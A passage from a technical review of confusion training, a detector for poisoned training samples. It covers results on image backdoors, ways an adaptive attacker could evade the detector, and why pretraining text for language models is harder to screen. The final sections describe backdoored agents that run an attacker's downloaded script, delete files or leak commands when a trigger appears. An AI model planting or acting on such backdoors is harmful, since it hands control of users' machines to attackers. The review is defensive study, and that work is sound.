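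At high poison rates, CT found 63% of the Blend poison when a fifth of the dataset was poisoned, but none when half of it was. Poisoning half the dataset is at the limit of what CT's threat model allows. At that rate, a person who looked through a few dozen random images would probably notice a patch, but might miss a faint blended picture or a warp.

Whether the backdoor survives depends more on the number of poison samples missed than on the percentage found. Pan and colleagues found that about 30 missed samples were often enough for an ASR above 30%. In their main comparison, CT found 98.1% of the Blend poison at a 5% poison rate, which left nearly 50 samples, and the retrained model had an ASR of 31%. By the standard of Qi and colleagues, CT failed as a defense in this case despite succeeding as a detector. In the 2023 tests, CT missed almost 90 WaNet poison samples, but the ASR was 1%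 because WaNet needs far more poison to work.

### Tests by other groups

Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, Pan and colleagues measured an average TPR of 83.5% and FPR of 5.0% for CT. Excluding Narcissus, which CT missed entirely, the average TPR is 97.5%, close to the developers' own results. The FPR is higher than in the 2023 tests, as one would expect with a smaller clean set.

CT did less well when Pan and colleagues used it to screen data for fine-tuning all layers of an existing network. It found 95% of the patch poison but also flagged 10% of the clean images, and it found 78% of the Sleeper Agent poison.

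The broadest later test comes from Yang and colleagues (November 2026), who used CT as a baseline for their own detector, SCR. They gave CT 30 clean samples per class and ran it in 30 settings on three datasets. The table shows TPR and FPR. FTrojan alters an image's frequencies. BAAT and COMBAT are clean-label attacks. BAAT uses a natural-looking attribute of the image as its trigger, and COMBAT trains a second network to generate its trigger.

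| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 95.2% / 4.0% | 77.8% / 1.0% | 100% / 0.7% |
| Blend | 100% / 1.0% | 100% / 1.1% | 99.8% / 0.6% |
| BPP | 0% / 1.6% | 0% / 2.2% | 99.1% / 0.8% |
| FTrojan | 100% / 0.9% | 0% / 0.1% | 100% / 0.5% |
| ISSBA | 98.2% / 1.9% | 88.0% / 0% | 100% / 1.2% |
| Adap-Blend | 0% / 5.6% | 98.6% / 0.4% | 85.0% / 3.9% |
| TaCT | 82.7% / 5.0% | 95.2% / 1.5% | 99.5% / 1.6% |
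| WaNet | 96.8% / 3.2% | 0% / 3.8% | 99.6% / 0.2% |
| BAAT | 100% / 4.9% | 98.0% / 1.8% | 0% / 1.7% |
| COMBAT | 90.8% / 1.7% | – | – |
| CL | 100% / 1.0% | – | – |
| SIG | 99.4% / 3.3% | – | – |
| Average | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% |

CT found at least 77% of the poison in 24 of the 30 settings, usually more than 95%, and none in the other six. The averages are misleading because they combine these two outcomes. Someone who runs CT once on one dataset should therefore expect it to find either most of the poison or none of it, and won't be able to tell which from the list of flagged samples.

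Yang and colleagues describe their figures as averages of ten runs. If so, CT failed in all ten runs in each of these six settings. But every CT detection rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of poison samples. On CIFAR-10, for instance, 98.24% of ISSBA's 2,500 samples is 2,456. Sixteen of the rates lie between 0% and 100%, and averages of ten differing runs would be very unlikely to give whole numbers for all sixteen. Either the runs were nearly identical or the figures come from single runs, in which case a zero might be the result of one unlucky run.

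*SAGE*, from a third group in October 2026, includes CT in a test of clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 with 500 poison samples, and reports results only for the retrained models. Three of these attacks use Wicked Oddities, which leaves the trigger unchanged and selects the target-class images that are most useful to poison. After CT cleaned the data, the ASR was still 81% with a patch, 57% with a blended picture and 76% with the SIG pattern, compared with 90% to 94% without a defense. In the 2023 tests, which used twice as many poison samples, CT reduced the ASR of ordinary SIG to 0.1%.

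SPECTRE did no better than confusion training on two of the three Wicked Oddities attacks and worse on the third. Activation Clustering did worse than confusion training on all three, so these attacks seem hard for detectors in general.

*SAGE* also covers attacks that use no trigger and only try to make the model misclassify one particular image. CT was not designed for them. Bullseye Polytope, one such attack, succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials on CIFAR-10 without a defense and in 25% to 70% after CT.

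### Why CT sometimes finds nothing

The smaller clean set may not explain this result, though it is the most obvious candidate. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues gave CT 300 clean images instead of the default 2,000, but Qi and colleagues had tried 250, and CT still found 92.7% of Adap-Blend's poison. Yang and colleagues also planted 500 poison samples, compared with Qi and colleagues' 150, which should have made detection easier.

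The other datasets also count against this explanation. Thirty images per class comes to 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, both more than the default. On ImageNet, confusion training had worked with only five images per class.

CT's failures depended on the combination of attack and dataset, and none of these attacks defeated it on all three datasets. CT missed BPP on two datasets but found 99% of it on the third. It missed FTrojan on CIFAR-100 but found all of it on the other two. The results for WaNet were roughly the same as for FTrojan.

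With Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, CT probably failed because it selected other classes and never cleaned the target class. It flagged none of the 500 poison samples but about 2,750 clean images, more than half the number in a class. If it had flagged that many images in the target class, it would almost certainly have hit some of the poison by accident. Yang and colleagues do not list the selected classes, so this explanation is an inference from the published rates. It fits five of the six failures. In the sixth, FTrojan on CIFAR-100, CT flagged only about 30 images, so it seems to have selected hardly anything.

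CT's rule for selecting classes makes such a mistake plausible. For each class, it splits the samples into those whose label the inference model predicts and the rest, and reduces their latent representations to two dimensions. It then compares how well the data fit one bell curve versus two, one for each group. CT selects the class if the samples are on average more than twice as likely under two curves as under one (L > 2, where L is the geometric mean of the per-sample likelihood ratios).

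A simplified case shows what this requires. Suppose that both groups have the same spread and that their centers lie d standard deviations apart. If ε is the share of the class whose label the model predicts, then

L = √(1 + ε(1 − ε)·d²)

and L exceeds 2 only if d is greater than √(3 / (ε(1 − ε))). Suppose further that the model fits all the poison in the target class and none of the clean samples. With 150 poison samples and 5,000 clean ones, the two groups must then lie about 10 standard deviations apart. With 500 poison samples, about 6 are enough. But if the model still fits a fifth of the images in some clean class, a distance of 4.3 suffices there. A clean class that the confusion batches have disrupted poorly can therefore pass the test more easily than a class with a little poison in it.

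This shows how CT can select the wrong class, but not why it did so for Yang and colleagues and not for Qi and colleagues. By the same formula, 500 poison samples should be easier to notice than 150. The inference model may have lost the backdoor during the confusion steps. It would then no longer fit the poison, and no class test could find the poison. The two groups may also have trained their networks or prepared the attack differently.

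Two measurements would help show why confusion training misses poison: the share of poison samples whose label the inference model predicts before the class test, and the list of classes selected. If the share is high, the class test is at fault, and if it is low, the confusion steps are. A researcher who planted the poison could easily record both measurements, but the published comparisons include neither.

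### Papers that favor their own detector

The 2023 tests and all of these later tests come from researchers presenting their own detectors. They usually know their own method best and spend the most time getting it to work. The average TPR on CIFAR-10 shows how much this may matter. CT's average in its own paper is calculated from the 11 attacks above.

| Detector | In its own paper | In papers on other detectors |
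|---|---|---|
| CT | 99.0% | 83.5% (Pan and colleagues), 80.3% (Yang and colleagues) |
| ASSET | 95.8% | 20.3% (the AGPD paper) |
| AGPD | 96.7% | 71.2% (Yang and colleagues) |

Differences in the attacks and poison rates tested explain part of each gap between papers. For example, CT's average in the ASSET paper includes the Narcissus attack, which Qi and colleagues had not tested.

Differences in the attacks cannot explain everything, though. Pan and colleagues found 98% of the patch poison with ASSET using only ten trusted images. In *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, which introduced AGPD, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave ASSET 100 trusted images and twice as much patch poison, but it found only 3%. They suspect the cause was their network, a variant of ResNet18 that ASSET's developers had not used. If they are right, a minor change of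 architecture was enough to make ASSET miss nearly all the poison.

Confusion training's detection results fell less than either rival's when other researchers ran the methods, and most of its drop comes from a few complete failures. A trial with planted poison samples on the user's own dataset is therefore more informative than any published average.

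## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

Most attacks described so far were designed to fool people or other detectors. An attacker who has read the CT paper could design poison to evade CT, and Qi and colleagues allow for such an attacker in their threat model. The attacker's success would depend on CT's assumptions about poison.

### What CT takes for granted

CT flags a sample if the inference model still predicts its label after the confusion steps. For this to catch poison, the network must be able to learn the backdoor even when ordinary features, such as wings, no longer predict the labels. The poison must also differ from clean images in some way not found in the reserved clean set. Otherwise the random labels break the link between the trigger and the target class, just as they do for ordinary features.

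Qi and colleagues argue that the backdoor in any successful attack must be learnable, because a model can't acquire a backdoor from samples it can't fit. But a successful attack only shows that a model can fit the poison in ordinary training, when all the usual features are available. The model may be unable to fit it once CT has scrambled those features.

An attacker could exploit this gap by making the backdoor depend on ordinary features, or by building the trigger from features of the target class. The attacker could also undermine CT's use of clean images by choosing a trigger that also occurs in them, or by leaving the trigger out of the training data. Poison spread thinly over many classes might also escape detection, because CT removes samples only from classes it flags as suspicious.

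### Backdoors tied to ordinary features

Some attacks in the 2023 tests, such as TaCT, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, already link the backdoor to the image's content, and CT found at least 94% of their poison samples.

Qi and colleagues added an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger makes the network assign every image to the next class in the list. On CIFAR-10, an airplane with the square is classified as an automobile, and an automobile with the square as a bird. The network therefore has to recognize the automobile before it can output "bird". At a poison rate of 1%, CT found 86.6% of the poison with an FPR of 2.2%. The retrained model had an ASR of 5.7% and an accuracy of 93.3%.

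CT thus missed about 67 of the 500 poison samples. Its TPR of 86.6% passed the 80% mark but was below 94.2%, its lowest in the main tests. The attack also made poisoned classes harder for the class test to detect, because each held only about 50 poison samples. By the simplified formula given earlier, so few samples would have to lie about 17 standard deviations from the clean ones for CT to select the class. The TPR means that CT still selected nearly every class. It might not have done so with 150 poison samples, the number in the main patch test, because each class would then have held only about 15.

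Qi and colleagues suspect that CT found so much of this poison because poison always lies outside the distribution of clean data, so a network can still fit it when CT disrupts what the network has learned about clean data. The way CT builds its confusion batches suggests another explanation. CT gives each clean image any label except the correct one, and to avoid the label "automobile", the network has to recognize automobiles. The network may therefore keep the knowledge that the all-to-all backdoor needs, even though it no longer answers correctly. Nobody has tested this explanation, but unlike the hypothesis of Qi and colleagues, it predicts that CT will have trouble with poison that looks even more like the target class than ordinary images do.

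### Triggers that leave no artifact

Qi and colleagues also tried an attack whose trigger is a rotation rather than an added pattern. The attacker rotates some training images and gives them the target label. At a poison rate of 1%, CT found 83.6% of the poison samples and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the clean ones. That is the lowest TPR they report for a named attack with the default setup, and it left about 82 poison samples in the data. The retrained model had an ASR of 7.2% and an accuracy of 92.9%.

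The paper's discussion of the rotation and all-to-all attacks doesn't include the attack success rate (ASR) without a defense. An ASR of 7.2% after cleaning is a larger improvement if the trigger originally worked on nearly every image than if it worked on a third of them.

Rotation is also a mild test of CT's reliance on clean images. Tilted airplanes are common in photographs, but tilted ships and trucks are not, so many of the rotated images still look unusual. A harder test would use a trigger that occurs regularly in the reserved clean set, such as a certain background. The confusion batches would then contain the trigger with random labels, which would have much the same effect as a poisoned image in the reserved set. BAAT, whose trigger is a natural-looking attribute, comes closer to this harder test, and CT missed its poison on one of three datasets.

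### Why CT misses Narcissus

CT's clearest reported failure is against Narcissus, a clean-label attack that nobody optimized against CT. The attacker computes a faint pattern that strongly raises a network's score for the target class, then adds it to a few images of that class. If the target class is "airplane", the pattern concentrates the features the network uses to recognize airplanes.

Pan and colleagues ran CT on CIFAR-10 with 25 such images. CT flagged about 2,770 clean images and none of the poisoned ones. The attack succeeded on 99.7% of inputs before cleaning and 100% afterward.

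Pan and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the trigger and the real features of the target class. CT trains the network not to predict "airplane" from the features of an airplane, so the network also stops predicting it from the Narcissus pattern.

This contradicts the hypothesis that a network can always fit poison because poison lies outside the clean distribution. ASSET found 23 of the same 25 images, so they differ from clean ones in a way a network can detect, but that difference evidently did not make them easy to fit. The result agrees better with the explanation that the network still recognizes each class but has learned to avoid its label.

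Neither the small number of poison samples nor the faintness of the pattern is enough on its own to explain the failure. In the same study, CT found nearly all of the poison when 25 images carried a patch or a blended picture. Pan and colleagues limited the changes to 16 steps on the 255-step color scale for Narcissus and two other clean-label attacks, and CT found at least 95% of the poison from the other two. However, they used 500 poison samples for each of those two, so faintness and rarity together could still explain the failure.

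CT's class test could also have caused the miss, as it may have in the later tests. Pan and colleagues do not report how many of the 25 labels the inference model predicted before the class test.

### Poison that carries no trigger

In a hidden-trigger attack, the trigger appears only on the inputs that the attacker wants the trained model to misclassify, not in the training images. The attacker slightly changes training images of the target class so that training on them affects the network much as training on images with the trigger would. Someone who inspects the training set therefore sees correctly labeled pictures and no repeated patch.

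Pan and colleagues tested CT on two attacks of this kind:

| Attack | Training | Poison rate | TPR | FPR | ASR without defense | ASR after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | 1% | 95.2% | 5.4% | 76.7% | 2.2% |
| Sleeper Agent | Fine-tuning, all layers | 5% | 78.0% | 7.2% | 98.7% | 18.6% |
| Hidden trigger | Fine-tuning, last layer | 5% | 82.4% | 3.5% | 56.4% | 8.6% |

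CT reduced the ASR below 20% in all three cases, though only just in the second. CT can detect poison samples that don't contain the trigger the attacker will use later, probably because the small changes in those samples are themselves a pattern that the network can link to the label.

Label-only attacks give a detector less evidence, because the attacker changes only labels and leaves the images unaltered. In FLIP, the attacker chooses the labels so that a network trained on them will respond to a trigger that appears in none of the training images. Xu and colleagues tested FLIP and a second label-only attack, GCB, on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the labels changed. Without a defense, FLIP succeeded on 99% of inputs and GCB on 100%.

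Most of the eight existing defenses in their comparison did badly, with five leaving GCB with an ASR of at least 87%. Only DBD, which first trains the network on the images without their labels, brought the ASR of both attacks below 10%. CT was not among the eight, and the tests of CT described above include no label-only attack.

It is hard to predict how CT would do. Suppose the attacker has labeled an ordinary picture of a dog "airplane". The reserved clean set contains similar dogs, so the inference model learns to avoid the label "dog" for this picture. If it otherwise guesses at random among the other nine labels, CT would match only about one in nine of the changed labels, and the class test could reduce that share further. But the attack can work only if the network learns something from the changed labels, and the confusion steps might leave what it learned intact.

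A defender can look for changed labels more directly, since they do not match the pictures. Xu and colleagues use CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Their method flags a sample if CLIP assigns a low probability to its label. It also flags samples that a model trained on the suspect data fits unusually well early in training, which helps against clean-label attacks. After the model unlearned the flagged samples, FLIP had an ASR of 0.5% and GCB had an ASR of zero. This check covers a possible gap in CT, but it depends on a public model that can recognize the classes in question, so CLIP would be of little use for malware data.

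### An attack optimized against ASSET

Pan and colleagues went further with their own detector than Qi and colleagues did with CT, by optimizing noise that hides the poison from ASSET. The attacker, who even has the trusted images, first runs ASSET to get a network with parameters θ that gives poison a high loss. For each poison sample x, the attacker then looks for the noise δ that lowers this loss the most:

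δ* = argmin over δ of L_max(f(x + δ, θ))

The search takes 100 small steps per image. Afterward, the defender runs ASSET from the beginning on the altered dataset. The table compares the original attacks with the optimized ones.

| Attack | TPR, original | TPR, optimized | ASR without defense, original | ASR without defense, optimized | ASR after ASSET, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.5% | 60.6% | 96.5% | 93.1% | 58.3% |
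| Blend | 100% | 98.1% | 94.9% | 83.7% | 8.4% |
| WaNet | 90.7% | 65.3% | 99.4% | 41.2% | 11.4% |
| ISSBA | 95.6% | 80.6% | 92.6% | 84.1% | 22.5% |
| CL | 96.2% | 41.4% | 100% | 95.6% | 20.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | 96.6% | 85.4% | 76.7% | 34.2% | 2.4% |
| Narcissus | 92.0% | 36.0% | 99.7% | 25.3% | 5.5% |

By the 20% limit that Qi and colleagues use, three of the seven attacks got through.

ASSET became effective again when the defender also used the flagged samples to make the model unlearn the backdoor. Every attack's ASR fell to at most 3.2%, but accuracy fell to 71% under CL because ASSET had wrongly flagged 37% of the clean images. A CT user would face the same problem when poison is rare, since more than nine in ten flagged images can then be clean.

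An attacker might do better by addressing two limitations of this attack. First, the formula favors noise that hides the poison but has no term for keeping the backdoor effective, which may be why Narcissus's success rate fell from 99.7% to 25.3% before any defense. Second, the attacker optimizes against one trained copy of ASSET, whereas the defender trains a new one on the altered data.

The optimized attacks did much worse when the attacker used a different network from the defender's, so Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping the network secret removes much of the risk. This is harder for CT users, because only two networks are known to work reliably with CT and an attacker could prepare for both.

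BaDExpert also got its lowest score against a trigger optimized to evade it. In both cases, the optimized attack revealed a weakness that the standard attacks had not.

### How strong the evidence for CT is

Qi and colleagues call CT "quite robust" to adaptive attacks. They tested it on kinds of attack that seemed promising against CT, such as those that tie the backdoor to ordinary features. However, they took these attacks from earlier papers and did not adjust any of them in response to CT's behavior. Their threat model lets the attacker know the defense, but the attackers in their tests don't use that knowledge. The results therefore show how CT handles several unfavorable kinds of poison, but not how much a determined attacker could achieve against it.

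The developers acknowledge part of this, describing CT as an empirical defense without a certified guarantee and saying they expect their analysis to help others design stronger attacks. In some later tests, CT found no poison at all even though the attackers had not optimized anything against it either, which is another reason not to read too much into the 2023 results.

Weak adaptive testing is common in this field. *SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defenses from nine leading security and AI conferences. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at the security conferences (67%) than at the AI conferences (55%). Abad and colleagues also write that researchers almost never test defenses against attackers who know them, which is hard to reconcile with the 58% figure. Many of the tests may be too weak to count, and the figure does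 not measure how hard anyone tried to break the defense.

The review also found that more than 73% of the defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Only about 5% of the papers report how long the defense takes to run. CT compares well on these points, since its developers report its running time and tested it on ImageNet and malware data.

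Abad and colleagues also reran 15 defenses (16 according to their abstract) with four networks, five attacks and several poison rates on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time. They did not retest CT or ASSET, though their review includes both among its 183 defenses. They did retest three methods described earlier, and the table gives the averages for those three at a poison rate of 1%.

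| Defense | CIFAR-100 ASR | CIFAR-100 ACC | ImageNet ASR | ImageNet ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |
| Meta-Sift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| BaDExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% | 57.3% | 76.8% |

Meta-Sift was the only defense that worked well on ImageNet, but it ruined the models' accuracy on CIFAR-100. BaDExpert kept the models accurate but left the backdoor mostly working, although its developers had reduced the average ASR to 5% on CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings and acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved some results, but a defender who doesn't know the attack would largely have to rely on the defaults too.

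These experiments show little about attackers who know the defense, because all five attacks were standard ones. They do show that Narcissus, the attack that most clearly defeats CT, does not work on every dataset. Without any defense, it worked on 47% to 84% of CIFAR-100 inputs, depending on the network, but on fewer than 2% of inputs on MNIST and ImageNet.

### What a fair adaptive test would include

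In a fair test, the attacker would have a working copy of CT and could revise the poison after seeing what CT flags. The defender would then run CT from scratch on the final dataset, with new random seeds. The computing time is manageable. At 150 minutes per run on CIFAR-10, an attacker with a single older graphics card could try 100 versions of the poison in about ten days.

The test would have to state what the attacker knows, because published threat models differ widely. Pan and colleagues give their strongest attacker the actual trusted images, while Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who may know that the defense exists but has no access to the victim's network. For CT, access to the reserved clean set matters most, because an attacker who has it knows exactly which features the confusion batches will scramble. A realistic attacker would more often have only similar images, so a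 good test would cover both cases.

It would also have to measure whether the poison still works. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue that researchers overestimate attacks when they study evading detection and surviving model repair separately. Planting more poison samples makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. They studied ways to detect and repair backdoored models, not to find individual poison samples, but the same tradeoff should apply to CT. The optimized version of Narcissus is an example of this tradeoff, since it hid most of its poison from ASSET but lost three quarters of its effect.

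For each version of the poison, researchers should therefore report the ASR without a defense, CT's TPR and FPR, and the retrained model's ASR and accuracy. They should repeat this for several numbers of poison samples and include the original attack as a baseline. If CT misses both the optimized and the original poison, the result is not evidence that the optimization helped the attack evade CT.

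Repeating each test also matters. When Abad and colleagues ran a patch attack ten times against each defense on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defenses. An attacker who can submit poison only once cares about the typical run, but one who can contribute to many datasets may be content with an occasional success.

The test should also include simple attacks. One defense in the review, which separates the training data into compatible groups, left an ordinary patch attack on CIFAR-100 with an ASR of 93.8%. A change to CT that stops an optimized attack, such as a different confusion factor, could also make it worse at detecting a plain square trigger in the corner of an image.

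## Why training text for language models is harder to screen

Qi and colleagues built CT for classifiers and tested it on images and program files. A language model writes text instead, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model chooses each one from a vocabulary that often holds more than 100,000. Developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast body of general text, much of it from the web. Then they fine-tune it on smaller sets of conversations and tasks. Pretraining lowers the average of

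−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, θ)

over all tokens xₜ, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next.

### No fixed labels and no target class

In language model training, the next token is the label, so a version of confusion training for text is easy to specify. The model would train on the suspect documents unchanged and on trusted documents whose correct next tokens are replaced with random ones, with the trusted documents weighted much more heavily. The model would lose its ability to continue ordinary text, and the screener would flag the documents that the model could still predict.

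A poison image has one label, which serves the attack, whereas a poison document has hundreds or thousands, one for each token to be predicted, and perhaps 20 of them matter to the attacker. Suppose that confusion training pushes the loss on ordinary tokens up to 12, about what a model gets by guessing evenly among 150,000 tokens, but the model still predicts a planted 20-token command perfectly. A 200-token document containing the command then has an average loss of 10.8. That is only 1.2 below the loss on ordinary tokens, and clean documents could easily differ from each other by more. Scoring short passages would help, but the web has many passages that are as easy to predict as a planted command, such as license notices and cookie warnings that appear on millions of pages.

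Confusion training also uses classes to limit false positives, by removing samples only from classes that look suspicious. Without classes, it would flag every passage the model still fits. A screener could group documents by website or topic instead, but an attacker can spread the poison evenly across those groups.

These difficulties don't arise when developers fine-tune a language model to sort texts into fixed classes, such as positive and negative reviews. CT could run on that data much as it does on images.

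### How little poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to that time. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smallest on half and on double that amount. Each poison document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

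The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poison documents, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German and one that makes a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. In each case, success depended mainly on the number of poison samples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

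The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. CT concentrates poison by discarding the samples with the highest loss until only 1% of the dataset remains in the last round. The table shows the highest concentration of poison it could reach if it never discarded any poison.

| | CIFAR-10, 150 images | 600M parameters, 250 documents | 13B parameters, 250 documents |
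|---|---|---|---|
| Poison rate at the start | 0.3% | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Highest possible rate in the last round | 30% | 0.35% | 0.016% |
| Share of data to discard to reach 30% | 99% | 99.99% | 99.9995% |

For the largest model, even a perfect series of rounds would end with a poison rate far below the one at which CT starts on CIFAR-10. More rounds could in theory close this gap, but the poison would have to stay among the easiest 0.0005% of the corpus until the end. If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant, the problem also gets worse as training sets grow.

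The confusion steps have a similar difficulty. In 6,000 steps on CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 images, the network trains on poison samples about 2,300 times, which preserves the backdoor while the network loses everything else it learned. For a language model trained with batches of 800,000 tokens, one pass through 260 billion tokens takes 325,000 steps, so 6,000 steps would include only four or five poison documents.

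CT would also look for samples the model fits, which is the wrong sign for this backdoor. The model can learn to write gibberish after the trigger, but it can't predict which random tokens come next, so most of each poison document keeps a high loss however the model trains. Training on random tokens in the confusion batches would also teach the model to write gibberish even without the trigger.

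At CT's ImageNet FPR of 0.1%, a filter would throw out 260 million of 260 billion tokens, a loss the developer would hardly notice. Missed poison is the harder problem. If the attacker planted 1,250 documents, a filter with a TPR of 80%, Qi and colleagues' threshold for success, would leave 250 behind. To cut 10,000 planted documents to the 100 that failed in these experiments, the filter needs a TPR of 99%. Writing more documents is easy for an attacker, at least compared with getting them into the corpus.

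### A pretraining backdoor that runs commands

Gibberish is easy to measure and does limited harm. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The researchers pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained them as agents. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it, so the attacker could change what the script did at any time.

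Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 short documents in the most effective design. All later training was clean: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on a target company's machines without the attacker putting it there.

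Hu and colleagues drew 32 responses to each test prompt. Their headline figure, 92.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, is the share of prompts for which at least one response contained the attacker's command. The table also gives the share of individual responses that contained it.

| Model size | File path, any of 32 | File path, single response | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single response |
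|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 responses contains the command makes sense for an attacker who gets many attempts, since an agent may encounter the trigger repeatedly. But a user who runs one command after a file-path trigger has about a one in two chance of getting the attacker's command, not the nine in ten that this count gives. The rare-string trigger works very unevenly. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per response, 32 responses would produce the command on 44% of prompts. The actual figure is 10.5%, so the backdoor must activate fairly often on a few prompts and almost never on the rest, and a small test could easily miss it.

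Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor either. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses, and they scored as well as unpoisoned models on standard benchmarks. Right after pretraining, the 4B model with the file-path trigger produced the command for only 30% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. The figure rose to 92% after clean fine-tuning taught the model the format of a conversation. Testing only the pretrained model would therefore have underestimated the danger.

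These results do not show that 250 documents can plant a working command. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the backdoor remained but was weak. The 4B model with the rare string produced the command within 32 tries for 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8%.

The poison was also hard to group. Hu and colleagues had a language model write it on 10,000 topics in 50 styles, from changelogs to forum answers, so each topic contained about 50 poison documents. A class test that sorted the corpus by topic would have had little poison to detect in each class.

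### Backdoors that need the skills CT destroys

CT works if a network can lose its ordinary abilities and keep the backdoor. This is plausible when a corner patch on an image triggers the backdoor, but a hidden behavior in a language model may depend on those abilities.

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents were sample conversations in which the trigger appears and the assistant replies with the command. Others stated the rule in prose, such as a note about a software update that mentions which command now goes with a certain path. With the file-path trigger and the 4B model, the attack succeeded on 3.2% of prompts when the poison was written as conversations and 92.7% when it was written as prose. Hu and colleagues suspect that the model learns the prose as a fact about the world and later applies it in a format the poison never showed. A model that confusion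 training has left unable to read a software note might not learn that fact. But it might still link one string of characters to another, which could be enough for confusion training to detect the poison. The comparison doesn't show which would happen.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft published on November 12, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can also make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured an attack of this type on models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The trigger was in material that the agent reads during a task, such as a file in a code repository. Depending on the version of the attack, the agent then deleted the user's files, leaked the user's commands or gave the attacker access to the machine.

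The models in this experiment write out their reasoning before they act, and the poison samples included reasoning that mentioned the trigger and the planned command. With this reasoning, the version of the backdoor that leaks commands worked on 94.8% of trials in unfamiliar repositories for the smaller model and 84.1% for the larger. Without it, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero. The backdoor therefore depended on the same step-by-step reasoning that the agent uses for legitimate tasks, and confusion training would disrupt that reasoning too.

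Syros and colleagues also restricted the backdoor to one program for running agents. The models then attacked only when the trigger was present and the program offered a certain tool. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials for one model and 95% for the other when the tool was available, and in none when it wasn't. This resembles the source-specific attacks on image classifiers, so a tester needs the right software as well as the right trigger.

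Later training did not remove the backdoor. After a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks, the smaller model had an attack success rate of 96.2% and beat the unpoisoned model on one of two coding benchmarks, so a user comparing scores would have had a reason to prefer it.

However, the poison made up a large share of the data, with one poison sample for every two or four clean ones in a set built from about 2,400 solved tasks. Anyone who read a few dozen samples would also notice reasoning that openly announces a trigger. An attacker can avoid that inspection by publishing only the finished checkpoint, which also leaves no dataset for CT to screen.

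### Trusted text for everything on the web

CT's trusted sample has to cover only ten kinds of object for CIFAR-10, but for a pretraining corpus it has to cover novels, legal notices, program code, error logs and chat in dozens of languages. The model may go on fitting whatever the sample leaves out, so if the trusted text came from books and encyclopedias, CT could flag every genuine software note along with the poisoned ones.

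Rare poison makes a trusted set easier to obtain, because a screener may be able to draw it at random from the suspect data, unlike with CIFAR-10. If web documents average 1,000 tokens, 260 billion tokens make 260 million documents. A random draw of 10,000 documents then has only a 1% chance of including any of 250 poison documents, and it comes from the same distribution as the corpus. At the poisoning rate Hu and colleagues used, the same draw would contain about 50 poison documents.

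Even a clean random sample would probably miss a type of text that makes up one document in 100,000. The corpus would still contain 2,600 such documents, ten times the number of poisoned ones.

The trusted text must also be free of the trigger, which nobody can guarantee for a trigger like the file path. Genuine documents can contain "anthropic" in a path, and including them in the confusion batches would weaken the backdoor.

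### Whether a small model can screen for a large one

On images, CT takes about as much compute as two ordinary training runs because it uses few confusion steps. On text, the confusion steps would have to cover the whole remaining corpus in every round to include each poison document once. With a trusted batch of equal size at each step, a round would take the compute of three passes instead of one, and six rounds would take 1.77 × 3, or about 5.3 pretraining runs.

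A small screening model would reduce the compute needed, as it did on ImageNet. Compute grows roughly with parameter count, so using a 0.6B-parameter model to screen data for a 13B one would add about a quarter to the compute of the main run, and proportionally less for larger models. The saving disappears if the two models are close in size. Hu and colleagues needed about 18 GPU-days to pretrain their 0.6B model and 72 for their 4B one, so 5.3 runs of the small model would take more GPU time than pretraining the large one.

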